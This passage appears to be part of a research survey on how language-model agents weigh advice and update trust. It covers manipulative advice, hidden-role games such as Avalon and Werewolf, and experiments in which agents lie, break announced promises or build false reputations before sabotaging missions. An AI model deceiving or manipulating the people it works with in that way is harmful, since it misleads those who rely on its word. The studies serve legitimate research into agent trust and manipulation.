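The label carried no information in this experiment, but the models had no way to detect this. If each of nine independent experts is right 80% of the time, their agreement has a likelihood ratio of about 262,000, which should outweigh most doubts. Llama gave the experts much less weight. When all nine were wrong, its odds moved toward their answer by a factor of about 2,900 on average, which would be justified if each expert were independently right 71% of the time. The same calculation gives 60% for advisers labelled as language models and 56% for those labelled as friends. Llama's reliance on experts looks modest by this measure, but it could still be misplaced when the answer is in the text it was given.

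*Who Endorsed It?* (2026) reports that models' accuracy fell further after a wrong endorsement from a board-certified physician than after one from a medical student, and that reasoning models were about as susceptible as others. The prompt supplied these credentials, whereas a Werewolf player has to vouch for itself. The closest test of self-described expertise is *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which found that seven models, including GPT-5.4, generally gave way more often to users who claimed to be experts in the field. Anyone can make such a claim, so it should count for less than a verified qualification.

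### Judging a proposal without hearing the argument

One possible correction is to have the model assess a proposal without seeing the argument for it. Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tried this with six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models had to find a safe download, choose a genuine bargain or pick a secure code change while another model advised them. Bad advice lowered their success rate by 41 percentage points on average, and good advice raised it by 20. The models could tell good advice from bad when asked, but often didn't act on the difference. On a scale from −1 to 1, they rated the recommended action −0.47 on average when the advice was bad and 0.54 when it was good.

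Robinson and colleagues then split the work among three separate requests to the model. One extracts the recommended action from the advice, another rates that action without seeing the advice, and a third chooses an action independently. A short program uses the rating to update a trust score for the adviser with a cautious version of Bayes' rule. It follows the advice only if that score exceeds the model's estimated success rate when acting alone. This system recovered 36 points under bad advice but lost 17 under good advice. Warning the model that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18 points and lost 16.

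The way trust is calculated helps explain why the system also discards good advice. Trust starts at 0.5 and rises to 0.5 + 0.25v² after one recommendation with a positive rating v. A model that succeeds 70% of the time alone will therefore follow a first recommendation that conflicts with its own choice only if v is above 0.89. The average rating for good advice, 0.54, raises trust to just 0.57. Two of the three tasks allowed only one decision, so on those the system protected the model largely by ignoring the adviser, and there were no later rounds in which trust in an honest adviser could rise.

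## Tracking hidden roles with an outside calculation or with training

Robinson and colleagues built a system for handling advice in which a short program assessed the adviser. Researchers who study hidden-role games have extended this idea with software that tracks every player's possible role while the language model handles the conversation. Others have left the judgment to the model and trained it to interpret the game better.

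Much of this work uses Avalon, a game in which some of the evidence does not depend on what anyone says. In a simplified version for six players, four are good and two are evil. The evil players know each other's roles, while the good players know only their own. Each round, a leader proposes a team of two to four players for a mission, and everyone discusses the proposal and votes on it. If the team is approved, its members secretly vote for the mission to succeed or fail, and a single fail vote makes it fail. The good side wins after three successful missions, and the evil side wins after three failed missions or five rejected proposals in a row.

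### What a failed mission proves

Suppose Ann is good and the other players are Ben, Cat, Dan, Eve and Fay. Any two of these five could be the evil players, which gives ten possible pairs. Each player belongs to four of these pairs, so Ann should start by giving each a 40% chance of being evil.

Ann, Ben and Cat go on a mission, and it fails. Ann knows she didn't sabotage it, so Ben, Cat or both must be evil. This eliminates three possible evil pairs: Dan and Eve, Dan and Fay, and Eve and Fay. Of the seven pairs that remain, Ben is in four and Dan is in two. If a mission with Ann, Ben, Dan and Eve then fails, that also eliminates the pair of Cat and Fay.

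| Player | Chance of being evil at the start | After the first failure | After the second failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 40% | 57% | 67% |
| Cat | 40% | 57% | 50% |
| Dan | 40% | 29% | 33% |
| Eve | 40% | 29% | 33% |
| Fay | 40% | 29% | 17% |

Cat becomes less suspicious after the second failure without having done anything, because Ben could be responsible for both failures.

These figures assume that every remaining pair was equally likely to cause the failures. That assumption matters little after one failure: if each evil team member sabotages a mission 60% of the time, the chance that Ben is evil is 59% instead of 57%. It matters much more after a success. If evil players always sabotaged their missions, a successful mission by Ann, Ben and Cat would prove Ben and Cat good. If they do so only 60% of the time, Ben still has a 24% chance of being evil. A correct update therefore requires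 knowing how opponents behave as well as the rules.

### A program that holds the beliefs

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) describes GRAIL, an Avalon player that always plays on the good side. After each mission, a program records the team, the votes for it and the result. A small neural network trained on more than 100,000 past games uses this record to estimate how likely each player is to be evil. The program then combines these estimates with the facts that exactly two players are evil and that GRAIL is not one of them.

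The language model reads the chat and answers "increase", "decrease" or "same" for each player. The program converts the answer into a starting probability that the player is evil:

0.5 + β for "increase", 0.5 − β for "decrease", 0.5 for "same"

If β is 0.2, for example, "increase" multiplies the odds that a player is evil by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The researchers kept β close to 0 in early rounds and raised it later. GRAIL then chooses its actions by fixed rules. It proposes a team of the players it suspects least and, after the opening proposal, approves a team only if it rates every member less than 50% likely to be evil. The language model writes the messages that defend these choices.

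This design prevents the model from giving wild probabilities, but the size of each adjustment depends on the round rather than on what the player said, so a slight hesitation counts as much as a flat contradiction. The instructions also have the model consider votes, which the network has already counted, so the same vote can count twice. They also treat disagreement with GRAIL's beliefs as a possible sign that a player is evil, which could entrench an early mistake.

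The network may overrate votes in GRAIL's games, because some of its training games included Merlin, a good player who secretly knows who is evil, and GRAIL's did not. A vote against a team is stronger evidence when the voter might be Merlin. However, the researchers found that the network's estimates were somewhat underconfident after calibration, which they considered desirable.

GRAIL's final beliefs also differ from the probabilities in the table above. For each player, the program compares the best-scoring set of roles in which that player is evil with the best-scoring set in which the player is good. In Ann's example, the seven remaining pairs score equally, so this method would put all five players at 50%, regardless of how many pairs each player belongs to. The network's estimates would normally break such ties, but the results are better for picking likely suspects than for estimating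 how likely each one is to be evil.

### Results against models and people

When four copies of GRAIL, using GPT-4.1, played against teams of two evil agents, they won 60 of 80 games. Four copies of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 won 57. The difference is too small to show that GRAIL played better, but GRAIL wrote less than a tenth as much text. OpenAI's smaller reasoning model o4-mini won about 40% of its games.

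The outside calculation made a much larger difference with smaller models. Rahimirad and colleagues tested three sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1, with 40 games for each setup. The table gives the good side's win rates.

| Model size | GRAIL with Llama | GRAIL without the chat nudges | GRAIL with only the chat nudges | Llama alone | DeepSeek-R1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest (405B or 671B) | 98% | 60% | 42% | 10% | 85% |
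| 70B | 72% | 60% | 18% | 35% | 57% |
| 8B | 78% | 62% | 2% | 0% | 35% |

Agents using the calculation alone won about 60% of games at every model size, because the model did not influence their beliefs. (The paper's text gives 75% for the smallest model, but its chart shows 62%.) The nudges were a poor source of beliefs by themselves but improved the calculation at every model size, so the models extracted something useful from the talk.

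Better beliefs explain only part of GRAIL's advantage. The largest Llama won only 10% of games when it chose its own actions, partly because it agreed when evil players asked to join a team. GRAIL's fixed voting rule prevents this. The same model won 42% of games with only the nudges and the rule.

The researchers also recruited 44 people for games in which two humans played evil against one good human and three agents. GRAIL's side won 10 of 15 games, and o4-mini's side won 4 of 15. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054). GRAIL also voted on teams more accurately than the good human players in the same games. But it was less certain about human opponents than about language models, which may have been appropriate, since people could be better at hiding their roles.

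Some of GRAIL's success may depend on playing alongside copies of itself. Against an evil team run by o4-mini, a good team of another type of agent won 25% of games. Replacing one member with GRAIL didn't change the win rate, but replacing two raised it to 65% and three to 90%. This may be only because one vote in six has little influence. But GRAIL's copies also sent repetitive messages, and people found them easy to spot. The agents might have recognized one another by their style, which wouldn't help them judge an unfamiliar teammate.

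### When every claim counts as strong evidence

*CSP4SDG* takes the elimination of impossible roles further and requires no training. In this system, by Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025), a language model converts the record of a game into constraints. Hard constraints, such as "at least one member of this team is evil", eliminate assignments of roles. Soft constraints, which come from what players say and how they vote, change the scores of the assignments that remain:

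score = (a large weight for each claim the assignment satisfies) × (1 + small weights for the hints it satisfies)

Dividing each score by the total gives a probability.

The large weight makes the system treat players' claims as very likely to be true. Suppose that, after the first failed mission in Ann's game, Dan says "Ben is evil", and the weight is 100. Ben is evil in four of the seven remaining pairs, so the probability that he is evil rises from 57% to 400/403, or 99%. The result would be the same if Cat said it, even though Cat has an obvious reason to blame Ben. Xu and colleagues prove that the method is nearly exact when all claims are true, but players in these games lie. In the simplified model of Werewolf accusations, by contrast, an accusation from a probable wolf should lower suspicion of its target.

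Even so, the system did much better than language models on records of 17 Avalon games in which no good player had lied about a role. From the viewpoint of an ordinary good player, it gave the true roles an average probability of 56% using only hard constraints and 60% when it also used the players' talk. GPT-4o-mini gave them 13%, and GPT-4.1 and three other models of that generation did about as badly. A model that learned nothing from the game and guessed at random would score about 33%, so these models must have assigned high probabilities to wrong roles or produced faulty answers.

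Showing GPT-4o-mini the system's conclusions did not help from this viewpoint, where it scored 12%. In a separate set of Mafia games, the system was always right because the hostile players know everyone's side from the start. The model still gave the true roles only 89% when shown the system's correct answer. But on Avalon records without any dialogue, it reproduced the answers from the hard constraints almost exactly, so the dialogue seems to have interfered with its copying of the system's conclusions.

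### Beliefs that agents seldom follow

If an agent ignores the outside calculation, making that calculation more accurate will not help. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Belief-Conditioned LLM Agents in Hidden-Information Social Deduction Games*, recorded both the belief and the action in nine-player Werewolf, so they could see how often the two agreed. Their program updates its beliefs with this formula:

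change in log-odds = weight of the evidence × direction × credibility of the source

Suppose an accusation has a weight of 1 and points toward guilt, and the listener gives the accuser a credibility of 0.5. The odds that the target is a wolf then rise by a factor of about 1.65, so a suspicion of 33% becomes 45%. Unlike *CSP4SDG*, this program gives less weight to claims from players it distrusts. Anyone can trace a change in belief back to the three numbers, but the researchers chose those numbers by hand, so an update can be traceable and still be too large or too small.

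In 200 pairs of games with a DeepSeek model, giving the agents these beliefs raised the good side's win rate from 20.5% to 39.0%, but only about 21% of the agents' actions targeted their top suspect. Surprisingly, the good side won more often when only the wolves received the beliefs (31.3% of games) than when only the good players did (25.3%). Wolves already know who the wolves are, so the extra text may have distracted them. The researchers could not determine the cause. They had not tested shuffled beliefs, which would have shown whether the content mattered or just having a list of suspects.

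The calculation gave the good players only weak evidence about who the wolves were. When only the good players received it, its top suspect was a wolf 49% of the time, compared with 37.5% by chance. On average, it rated actual wolves only 4 percentage points more likely to be wolves than other players. Agents may be right to ignore such a weak recommendation, and a prompt that pushed them to follow it more closely did not improve their results.

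The beliefs may have helped by making agents more cautious. The witch, a player on the good side, can poison someone. Witches without the beliefs poisoned 7 wolves and 22 players on their own side, while witches with them poisoned 7 wolves and only 4 players on their own side. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that an agent does less harm when it can see how uncertain its suspicions are.

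### Two settings for how far a belief moves

The *Belief Engine*, by Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), lets researchers choose how readily an agent changes its mind. It tracks an agent's view of a proposition, such as whether voting should be compulsory, not its judgment of another player. The agent starts with a set of arguments and hears more during a debate. A separate model or classifier gives each argument a strength from 0 to 1, and a program adds them up:

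log-odds = sum of ± ln(1 + strength × setting)

Arguments in favor have a positive sign, and arguments against have a negative one. The setting for the starting arguments is called anchoring, and the setting for later arguments is called uptake. Suppose an agent starts with eight arguments in favor, each with a strength of 0.8, and anchoring is 0.7. Bringing the agent back to neutral would take 24 equally strong opposing arguments with uptake at 0.2, but only about six with uptake at 1.

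The settings worked as intended in 15-round debates. On a scale from −1 (against) to +1 (in favor), agents using GPT-4o-mini ended at +0.81 with an uptake of 0.2 and at −0.49 with an uptake of 1. Researchers can therefore control how far the belief moves, but these results don't show which setting is right. The formula also lets each argument at most double the odds, so an agent using it to judge other players would under-update on near-conclusive evidence.

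The program also counts only the stronger of two very similar arguments on the same side. This would stop five copies of one complaint from counting five times, but it could also discard evidence of a second failure if someone described it in the same words as the first.

No single pair of settings describes people well. The researchers replayed 2,495 records of people's opinions before and after a discussion. Assuming that nobody changed their mind gave a typical prediction error of 0.489, and the best settings reduced it only to 0.466. More than half of the participants did not change their minds. The program's predictions were much more accurate for people who had moved in the direction of the evidence, but the researchers could identify those people only after seeing their final opinions.

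### Training a model to read the game

Reinforcement fine-tuning scores a model's many attempts at a task and adjusts its weights to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, applied this method to open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. They first rewarded models only for winning, but the results were unstable. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended at 0.38. A model's judgments don't fully determine whether it wins, so the final result is weak evidence of which judgments were right.

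Rewarding the judgments themselves worked better. The model listed the players it thought were wolves, and the software compared the list with the actual wolves using F1, a score that penalizes both missed wolves and false suspects. If there are two wolves and the model names one wolf and one villager, it scores 0.5. In Avalon, the score was the share of players that the model assigned to the right side. The table shows one training run for each game with Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024.

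| Stage of the game | Score before training | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolf, day 1 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| Werewolf, day 2 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| Werewolf, day 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| Avalon, mission 1 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Avalon, mission 2 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Avalon, mission 3 | 0.41 | 0.80 |

Before training, the model's judgments got worse as evidence accumulated, but after training they were better later in the game than at the start. Training therefore helped most when the model had to combine evidence from several rounds, the same situation in which Llama's updates had become less coherent in the matrix game.

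Part of the gain in Avalon may come from learning how many evil players to expect, not from reading the evidence better. Calling everyone good would score at least 0.5, and the untrained model did worse than that simple rule after missions 2 and 3. But this would not explain why the trained model did so much better after the second mission than after the first. In Werewolf, scores from different days are not strictly comparable, because later days include only the games that lasted that long. The improvement seems reliable, since four separate Werewolf runs gained between 15 and 36 percentage points.

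The reward depends only on which players the model names, which limits its use for calibration. A model earns no more for being 90% sure that a player is a wolf than for being 55% sure. The reward also favors the true answer even when the evidence favored a different one. In the flight task, Bayesian teaching avoided this second problem by having models copy the best guess based on the available evidence. A program like GRAIL's could provide such guesses for hidden roles.

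Zhang and colleagues then trained models to play whole games, rewarding them both for identifying roles and for influencing votes. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained model controlled all the good players and won 72% to 96% of its games against wolves played by nine other models, including some much larger ones. Its F1 scores were modest, at 0.52 to 0.64. A team that votes together can win with imperfect beliefs, so the win rates overstate how well the model judged the other players. As with GRAIL, the good players may also have recognized one another's style. The researchers did not test the model against people.

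Asking a model to state its beliefs can help even without training. Telling Qwen3-4B to write down who it thought held each role raised the good side's win rate in Werewolf from 21% to 30%. Telling it only to plan how to influence others lowered the rate to 12%. A player who persuades others without a sound belief about the roles can lead the whole team to the wrong suspect. Giving the model both instructions raised the rate to 34%.

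### Choosing between calculation and training

An outside calculation is easier to correct than a trained model. If GRAIL rates the wrong player as likely to be evil, a researcher can check whether the mistake came from the network's estimate, the language model's adjustment or the way the program combined them. The program also includes every mission in its calculation and never allows more evil players than the rules do. A trained model may get either wrong, and its written reasons may not show what changed its judgment.

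Training has the advantage when most of the evidence is talk. An outside calculation requires someone to decide in advance how much a hesitation or a contradiction should count, and the systems described here did this crudely. A trained model can learn that the same words mean different things from different players. But Zhang and colleagues trained their models on particular games, and success against new opponents does not show that the skill would work under new rules. The puzzle training by Li, Chang and Garcia, for example, did not carry over to a new puzzle.

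Both GRAIL's network and the trained models had to learn from games in which the hidden roles were known. Such records would be much harder to collect for ordinary work, because an employer seldom finds out for certain whether a teammate was dishonest or just unlucky. Weights can be set by hand without these records, but the records are still needed to check whether the weights are right.

The two methods could also be combined. A program could apply the rules and keep the running total, while a trained model estimated how likely each message would be from a good player and from an evil one. A likelihood ratio would then replace GRAIL's fixed adjustment, so a flat contradiction could count for more than a slight hesitation.

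## Trusting, checking and forgiving a teammate

In ordinary teamwork, where nobody reveals hidden roles at the end, researchers can measure an agent's revealed belief about a teammate by how often it spends resources to check that teammate's work. Asking the agent how much it trusts the teammate is easier but less reliable. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) found it easy to get models to report high trust. Their measures of trust, which ranged from direct questions to indirect signs, were either barely correlated with one another or strongly negatively correlated.

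### A game in which checking costs a coin

In *Trust Between AI Agents*, Chen (2026) used paid checks to track trust as it formed, broke and recovered. Four agents, A to D, play a series of escape-room games. Each holds one arithmetic puzzle, and the four answers together make a password. For the other three puzzles, an agent sees who has endorsed an answer but not the answer itself. In each round it can pass, pay one of its four coins to solve a teammate's puzzle, or volunteer a password built from the endorsed answers. A correct password frees every surviving agent, and a wrong one kills the volunteer. If nobody volunteers, one agent dies at random. Agents that escape score the coins they have left, and those that die score nothing.

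A, B and C are copies of the model under test. D is a script that gives right or wrong answers on a fixed schedule. Nobody tells the others when D is wrong, so they can find out only by solving D's puzzle themselves and getting a different answer, or by working it out after a volunteer dies.

The rules show roughly what a check implies about an agent's beliefs. Suppose an agent with four coins doubts only D's answer, and let p be the chance that the answer is wrong. Volunteering at once earns 4(1 − p) coins on average, while checking first and then volunteering earns 3, so checking is better when p exceeds 25%. But a check uses up the agent's turn. If none of the others volunteers in that round, the agent has a one in four chance of dying, which cuts the average value of checking to 2.25 coins and raises the threshold to 44%. An agent that thinks D is 35% likely to be wrong might therefore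 check or not, depending on what it expects A, B and C to do.

Models also differ in how cautious they are with strangers. Chen therefore compares each model with a memoryless version of itself, which reasons normally within a game but carries nothing over to the next. If the version with memory checks a reliable teammate less, the difference must come from its experience of earlier games.

### Learning to stop checking

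The table shows how many checks the three copies together made per game, on average, in games where D was right. The numbers in parentheses are the checks aimed at D, calculated from Chen's totals and percentages. All six models date from 2025 or early 2026.

| Model | No memory | Memory, D always right | Memory, D wrong in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.86 (1.18) | 1.33 (0.16) | 2.11 (0.52) |
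| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.30 (1.25) | 2.20 (0.53) | 2.19 (0.54) |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.80 (0.20) | 0.42 (0.06) | 1.18 (0.56) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.64 (0.08) | 0.63 (0.00) | 2.76 (0.76) |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.94 (0.28) | 1.15 (0.07) | 2.32 (0.46) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.16 (1.58) | 5.69 (1.38) | 5.17 (1.12) |

When D was reliable, the first four models cut their checking by roughly 60% to 85%. GPT-5.4 mini cut it less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Chen had only 5 runs per model in this condition and 10 for each schedule of failures. The drops for the four larger models are statistically reliable, but comparisons between models are only descriptive.

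The reduction came mostly from the models checking the other copies of themselves less, as those copies had also been reliable. Opus made 3.53 fewer checks per game, of which only about 1.0 would have gone to D. GPT-5.1 made 2.38 fewer, of which 0.14 would have gone to D. The models may have learned that this team can be trusted, or only that volunteering in the first round works. Either way, the total reduction is a better measure of confidence in the whole team than of a judgment about one teammate.

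### Whom the models suspected after a failure

After one failure in the first game, most models reduced their checking less than they otherwise would have. Chen concludes that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then focused their checks on the teammate responsible, D, while the two Claude models rechecked the whole team. Compared with the memoryless version, D's share of checks rose from 7% to 48% for GPT-5.1 and from 3% to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but stayed near 25% for both Claude models.

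Judging by the number of checks, though, only GPT-5.1 clearly singled out D. Compared with the games where D was always right, Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 0.8 extra checks per game on D and 1.4 on teammates who had done nothing wrong. Its 28% share is also below the third that an even split among three teammates would give. Opus added about 0.4 checks on D and 0.4 on the others, and Sonnet's checking did not change.

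An agent is sometimes justified in suspecting innocent teammates. A volunteer's death, like a failed mission in Avalon, shows that someone was at fault but not who. An agent sure of its own answer should then give each of its three teammates about a one in three chance of being responsible. Once someone solves D's puzzle and gets a different answer, it should stop suspecting the others. Chen's averages cover all ten later games, so they do not show how much of the extra checking came before that point.

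The clearest test of broken trust is a schedule in which D is right for three games and then wrong for two. Opus made 1.33 checks when D was right and 2.51 when D was wrong, while Sonnet made 2.20 and 2.87. About nine tenths of Sonnet's extra checks were on D, so Sonnet did target D once it had reason to.

Trust returned more slowly than it had formed, which Chen likens to the human tendency to give bad impressions more weight than good ones. But simple counting has the same effect. Suppose an agent starts with no idea how often D fails and estimates the chance of a failure in the next game as

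(failures so far + 1) / (games so far + 2)

With a threshold of 25%, it stops checking D after three good games. If D fails in the first game, it needs to see six good games before it stops checking. With two failures it needs nine, which together make up all 11 games in Chen's series. Slow recovery alone is therefore not evidence of over-updating.

### Two failures together and two failures apart

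Chen's strongest argument that the models do more than count failures is that the timing of failures also mattered. When D failed in games 1 and 2, 57.3% of Sonnet's checks went to D. When D failed in games 1 and 5, only 23.7% did, even though the second failure was more recent. The figures for Opus were 52.7% and 36.8%. The total number of checks barely differed, so the timing mainly changed whom the models checked.

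Some of the gap comes from how the averages are calculated. When the failures are in games 1 and 2, every game in the average comes after both, but when they are in games 1 and 5, three of the nine games come after only the first failure. Averaged over the same games, the counting agent's estimates are 42% for failures in games 1 and 2, 39% for games 1 and 5, and 34% for games 4 and 5. Opus's results fall in the same order with larger differences, while Sonnet's results do not follow this order.

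Counting is also the wrong standard if a teammate can go through a bad spell, such as an outage or a faulty update. Suppose D fails in 10% of games normally and in 80% during a bad spell. It has a 20% chance of starting in a bad spell and a 10% chance of switching states after each game. Between games, the agent adjusts its belief to allow for a possible switch, as it would for any counterpart that can change. The last two columns give the correct probability that D is in a bad spell after five games, first for a D that never switches and then for one that can.

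| Games in which D failed | Opus: checks aimed at D | Sonnet: checks aimed at D | Bad state, if D never switches | Bad state, if D can switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 52.7% | 57.3% | 15% | 7% |
| 1 and 5 | 36.8% | 23.7% | 15% | 56% |
| 4 and 5 | 27.4% | 38.8% | 15% | 90% |

The last two rows have the same number of failures and the same most recent one. An agent that treats D's character as fixed should draw the same conclusion from both, but one that allows for bad spells should be much more suspicious when the failures are adjacent, because each failure makes it more likely that the other was part of a bad spell rather than a random slip. So a model can react more to clustered failures and still be following Bayes' rule.

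This does not fully explain the results. Sonnet reacted more to failures in games 4 and 5 than to failures in games 1 and 5, as expected from the example, but Opus did the opposite. In the example, three good games should also almost erase the effect of early failures. Yet Opus still aimed 55% of its checks at D in games 9 to 11 after failures in games 1 and 2, compared with 39% after failures in games 4 and 5. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were more suspicious after the later failures, which fits the example better.

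Chen suggests that the models simplify what they remember, so that two failures in a row become "D is unreliable" but two scattered ones do not. This is plausible because the agents carried a running summary from game to game, not a complete record. The agents may also have received different evidence depending on the timing of the failures. After a failure in game 1, they were probably still checking D in game 2, so they could trace the second error to D's puzzle. By game 5 they might have been checking less, and they could not have known from a volunteer's death alone whose answer was wrong.

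A better experiment would tell some agents that D's failures are independent and others that they come in spells. If the agents are reasoning about spells, the effect of clustering should disappear in the first group. If they are remembering a simplified story, the effect should appear in both groups and shrink when they get a full log instead of the summary. The experiment would also need to show agents every failure directly, compare schedules that end with the same failure, and measure only the games after it.

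### The price of never trusting

GPT-5.1 earned the most coins in all six conditions, from 3.80 per agent when D was always right to 2.60 when D failed in the first three games. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned the least each time, between 0.69 and 1.17. Across the conditions with failures, 84% of GPT-5.1's agents survived a game, compared with 44% of Flash's.

Some agents died because they trusted too easily. About 5% of GPT-5.1's agents died from volunteering a wrong password, compared with fewer than 1% of Flash's. But rounds in which nobody volunteered were the main cause of death for every model, accounting for 99% of Flash's deaths and 68% of GPT-5.1's.

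This result depends heavily on rules that make waiting deadly. A team might do better with agents like Flash if it could check everything safely and a single mistake would do serious harm. Flash's indecision may have come from self-interest rather than distrust. An agent that has spent three coins on checks knows the whole password, so it no longer has to decide whom to trust. It might still hold back because volunteering earns nothing extra and a teammate could take the risk instead. If three copies of a model all reason this way, nobody volunteers.

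The ranking of the other models depended on how reliable D was. When D was always right, Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 3.79 coins and Sonnet earned 3.08. When D failed in games 1 and 5, Gemini earned only 1.86 and Sonnet earned 2.70. A model that does well with reliable teammates can therefore be a poor choice for a team whose members often fail.

The escape-room experiment measures changes in trust only against each model's own habits, so it does not establish how much checking the evidence justified. Chen uses the term "over-verification" for the finding of an earlier paper, *Trust under fire* (2026), about what single models do after a failure. That term has the same problem, because checking is excessive only relative to some right amount. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026) provides a standard by specifying how partners behave and the penalty for each mistake, then comparing the model's choices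 with those that minimize the expected total penalty given the evidence. This lets researchers tell an agent that trusts too much from one that has good reason to trust.

### Trust scores after broken promises

A teammate can also lose trust by lying. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six games for ten rounds each, using GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick. In each round, every agent announced what it would do and then acted, but it was free to break its word. After each round, the agents rated one another from 1 (will definitely defect or lie) to 5 (reliably follows through), so the study recorded how their stated beliefs changed with new evidence. Shi and colleagues conclude that in groups where every agent used the same model, the scores moved in the right direction but were not always well calibrated.

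The paper has no Bayesian reference, but its data allow a rough comparison. In one game, agents decide how many of their five tokens to put into a shared pool. When all five agents were Claude, all broke their word in the first round, and most kept it from then on. The last column uses the counting formula from the escape-room example, applied to kept promises, with the result scaled linearly to the range from 1 to 5.

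| Round | Promises broken | Claude's average trust score | Score from counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 2 | 17% | 1.98 | 2.83 |
| 3 | 18% | 2.58 | 3.12 |
| 4 | 16% | 3.25 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 7% | 3.73 | 3.68 |
| 10 | 8% | 4.19 | 4.01 |

Claude seems to have over-updated at first. After one round it gave everyone the lowest score, though teammates kept 83% of their promises in the next round. Four teammates lying at once is stronger evidence about the group than one lie, but even pooling all four lies would give a score of about 1.7. Claude's scores then recovered faster than the counting agent's and were close to them from the fourth round on. The comparison assumes equal steps on the scale, which Claude was not told.

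These scores measure trust in a teammate's word, which can rise even if the teammate's behavior doesn't improve. In a game where diners split the bill, mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2 ordered the expensive dish in every round. At first they announced the cheap dish, but they soon began to announce the expensive one truthfully. Their trust in one another rose, although nobody was better off.

Trust is harder to infer from actions in this experiment. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round in the dining game, while the Claude agents earned 2.62. The gap appeared in the first round and never closed. Shi and colleagues suggest that Llama treated the others' announcements as commitments, which would mean it failed to learn from a series of broken promises. But agents in all-Llama groups also ordered the cheap dish almost every time, even though nearly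 all of them had announced the expensive one. Llama may just prefer the cheap dish, whatever it believes about the others.

### Forgiveness and long memories

An agent can resume cooperation quickly without having changed its mind about its counterpart. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), two agents repeatedly chose quantities, and both did best in the long run by keeping them low. The researchers made one agent exceed the cooperative level in the sixth round, and the other retaliated. When they made the offender choose a lower quantity than usual in the seventh round, the other returned to cooperation. The study describes this as trust falling to 0 and rising back to 1, but it calculated those values from the agents' moves, and a tit-for-tat player with no opinion about its opponent would produce the same record.

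Agents with longer memories tend to forgive less. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had copies of seven open models play four games for up to 500 rounds and varied how many past rounds the models could see. Cooperation declined with longer histories in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, gpt-oss 20B cooperated 92.1% of the time when it saw two past rounds and 20.6% when it saw 80. In the other ten combinations, cooperation stayed at 95% or above throughout.

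Agents cooperated much more when Liu and colleagues replaced the visible history with an equally long record of cooperation, so the length of the text alone did not cause the decline in cooperation. A single defection can provoke retaliation, and a long window keeps both in view for many rounds. An agent that gives all 80 rounds equal weight would be slow to notice that its counterpart had changed. But the study measured cooperation, not beliefs, and agents stuck in mutual defection may have judged one another correctly.

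Some evidence suggests that the problem lies partly in how the agents reason about the future. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, Mistral 7B, on written reasoning that focused on long-term consequences. When the model could see 80 rounds, its cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across four games, three of which it had not trained on. The training gave it no new information about its opponents. However, 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may simply have learned to cooperate.

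A model's forgiving language is a poor guide to its beliefs or actions. In *Persona Vectors in Games*, Sun and Zhang (2026) added a pattern associated with forgiveness to the activations of Qwen 2.5-7B. Another model then rated Qwen's answers as more forgiving. Yet in a game where a partner had betrayed it before, Qwen became less willing to hand over money, saying it would rebuild confidence with small amounts. The experiment changed a trait, so it does not measure how the model updates on evidence. Sun and Zhang also found that the patterns for being forgiving and for expecting forgiveness from others were partly separate, which is another reason not to infer one from the other.

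### Reputations that outlast a game

In Avalon, players who meet repeatedly can form reputations even if their roles change. *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (Ellawela, 2026) reports 188 games played by agents based on GPT-5.1. In the main series, the same five agents played 50 games. The software assigned roles at random for each game and revealed them at the end. The agents wrote notes about one another to use in later games.

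After 20 games, Ellawela counted positive words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in these notes. Over the next 30 games, the two most praised players joined 46% more approved mission teams than the two least praised. The difference was 38% after excluding teams on which players had put themselves.

If the agents took a good reputation as a sign that a player was on the good side in the current game, they over-updated. Roles were assigned at random, so having been good or evil in earlier games has a likelihood ratio of 1. At least one agent noticed this and warned in game 35 that "anchoring off past games can be a trap". The agents could reasonably carry over knowledge of how each player behaves in each role. In their notes, they called Bob "straightforward" 27 times after games in which he was good and never after games in which he was evil. But they wrote this after learning his role,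 so hindsight may explain the difference.

The study did not record what the agents believed before or after reading their notes, so it measures how reputation affected their choices, not how much they updated their beliefs. It also may not isolate the effect of reputation, because it compares only four players, whose names and order never changed, and Alice, who had the most praise, was also first on the list. Running the same series without memory, or swapping the names between games, would show whether the agents were responding to the notes or to something else about Alice.

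Evil players can also build a good record on purpose. They let early missions succeed before sabotaging later ones in 9 of 12 games when the model reasoned at medium or high effort, compared with 36% of other five-player games at low effort. Suppose these were the rates at which each evil player let a mission succeed, and a good player starts with a 50% belief that a teammate is good. A successful mission should then raise that belief to 74% at the 36% rate, but to only 57% at the 75% rate. The scripted teammate in the escape room could not wait for the others to stop checking, but a teammate able to wait could easily exploit an agent that checks less after a few good games.

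## Reading the other side in a negotiation

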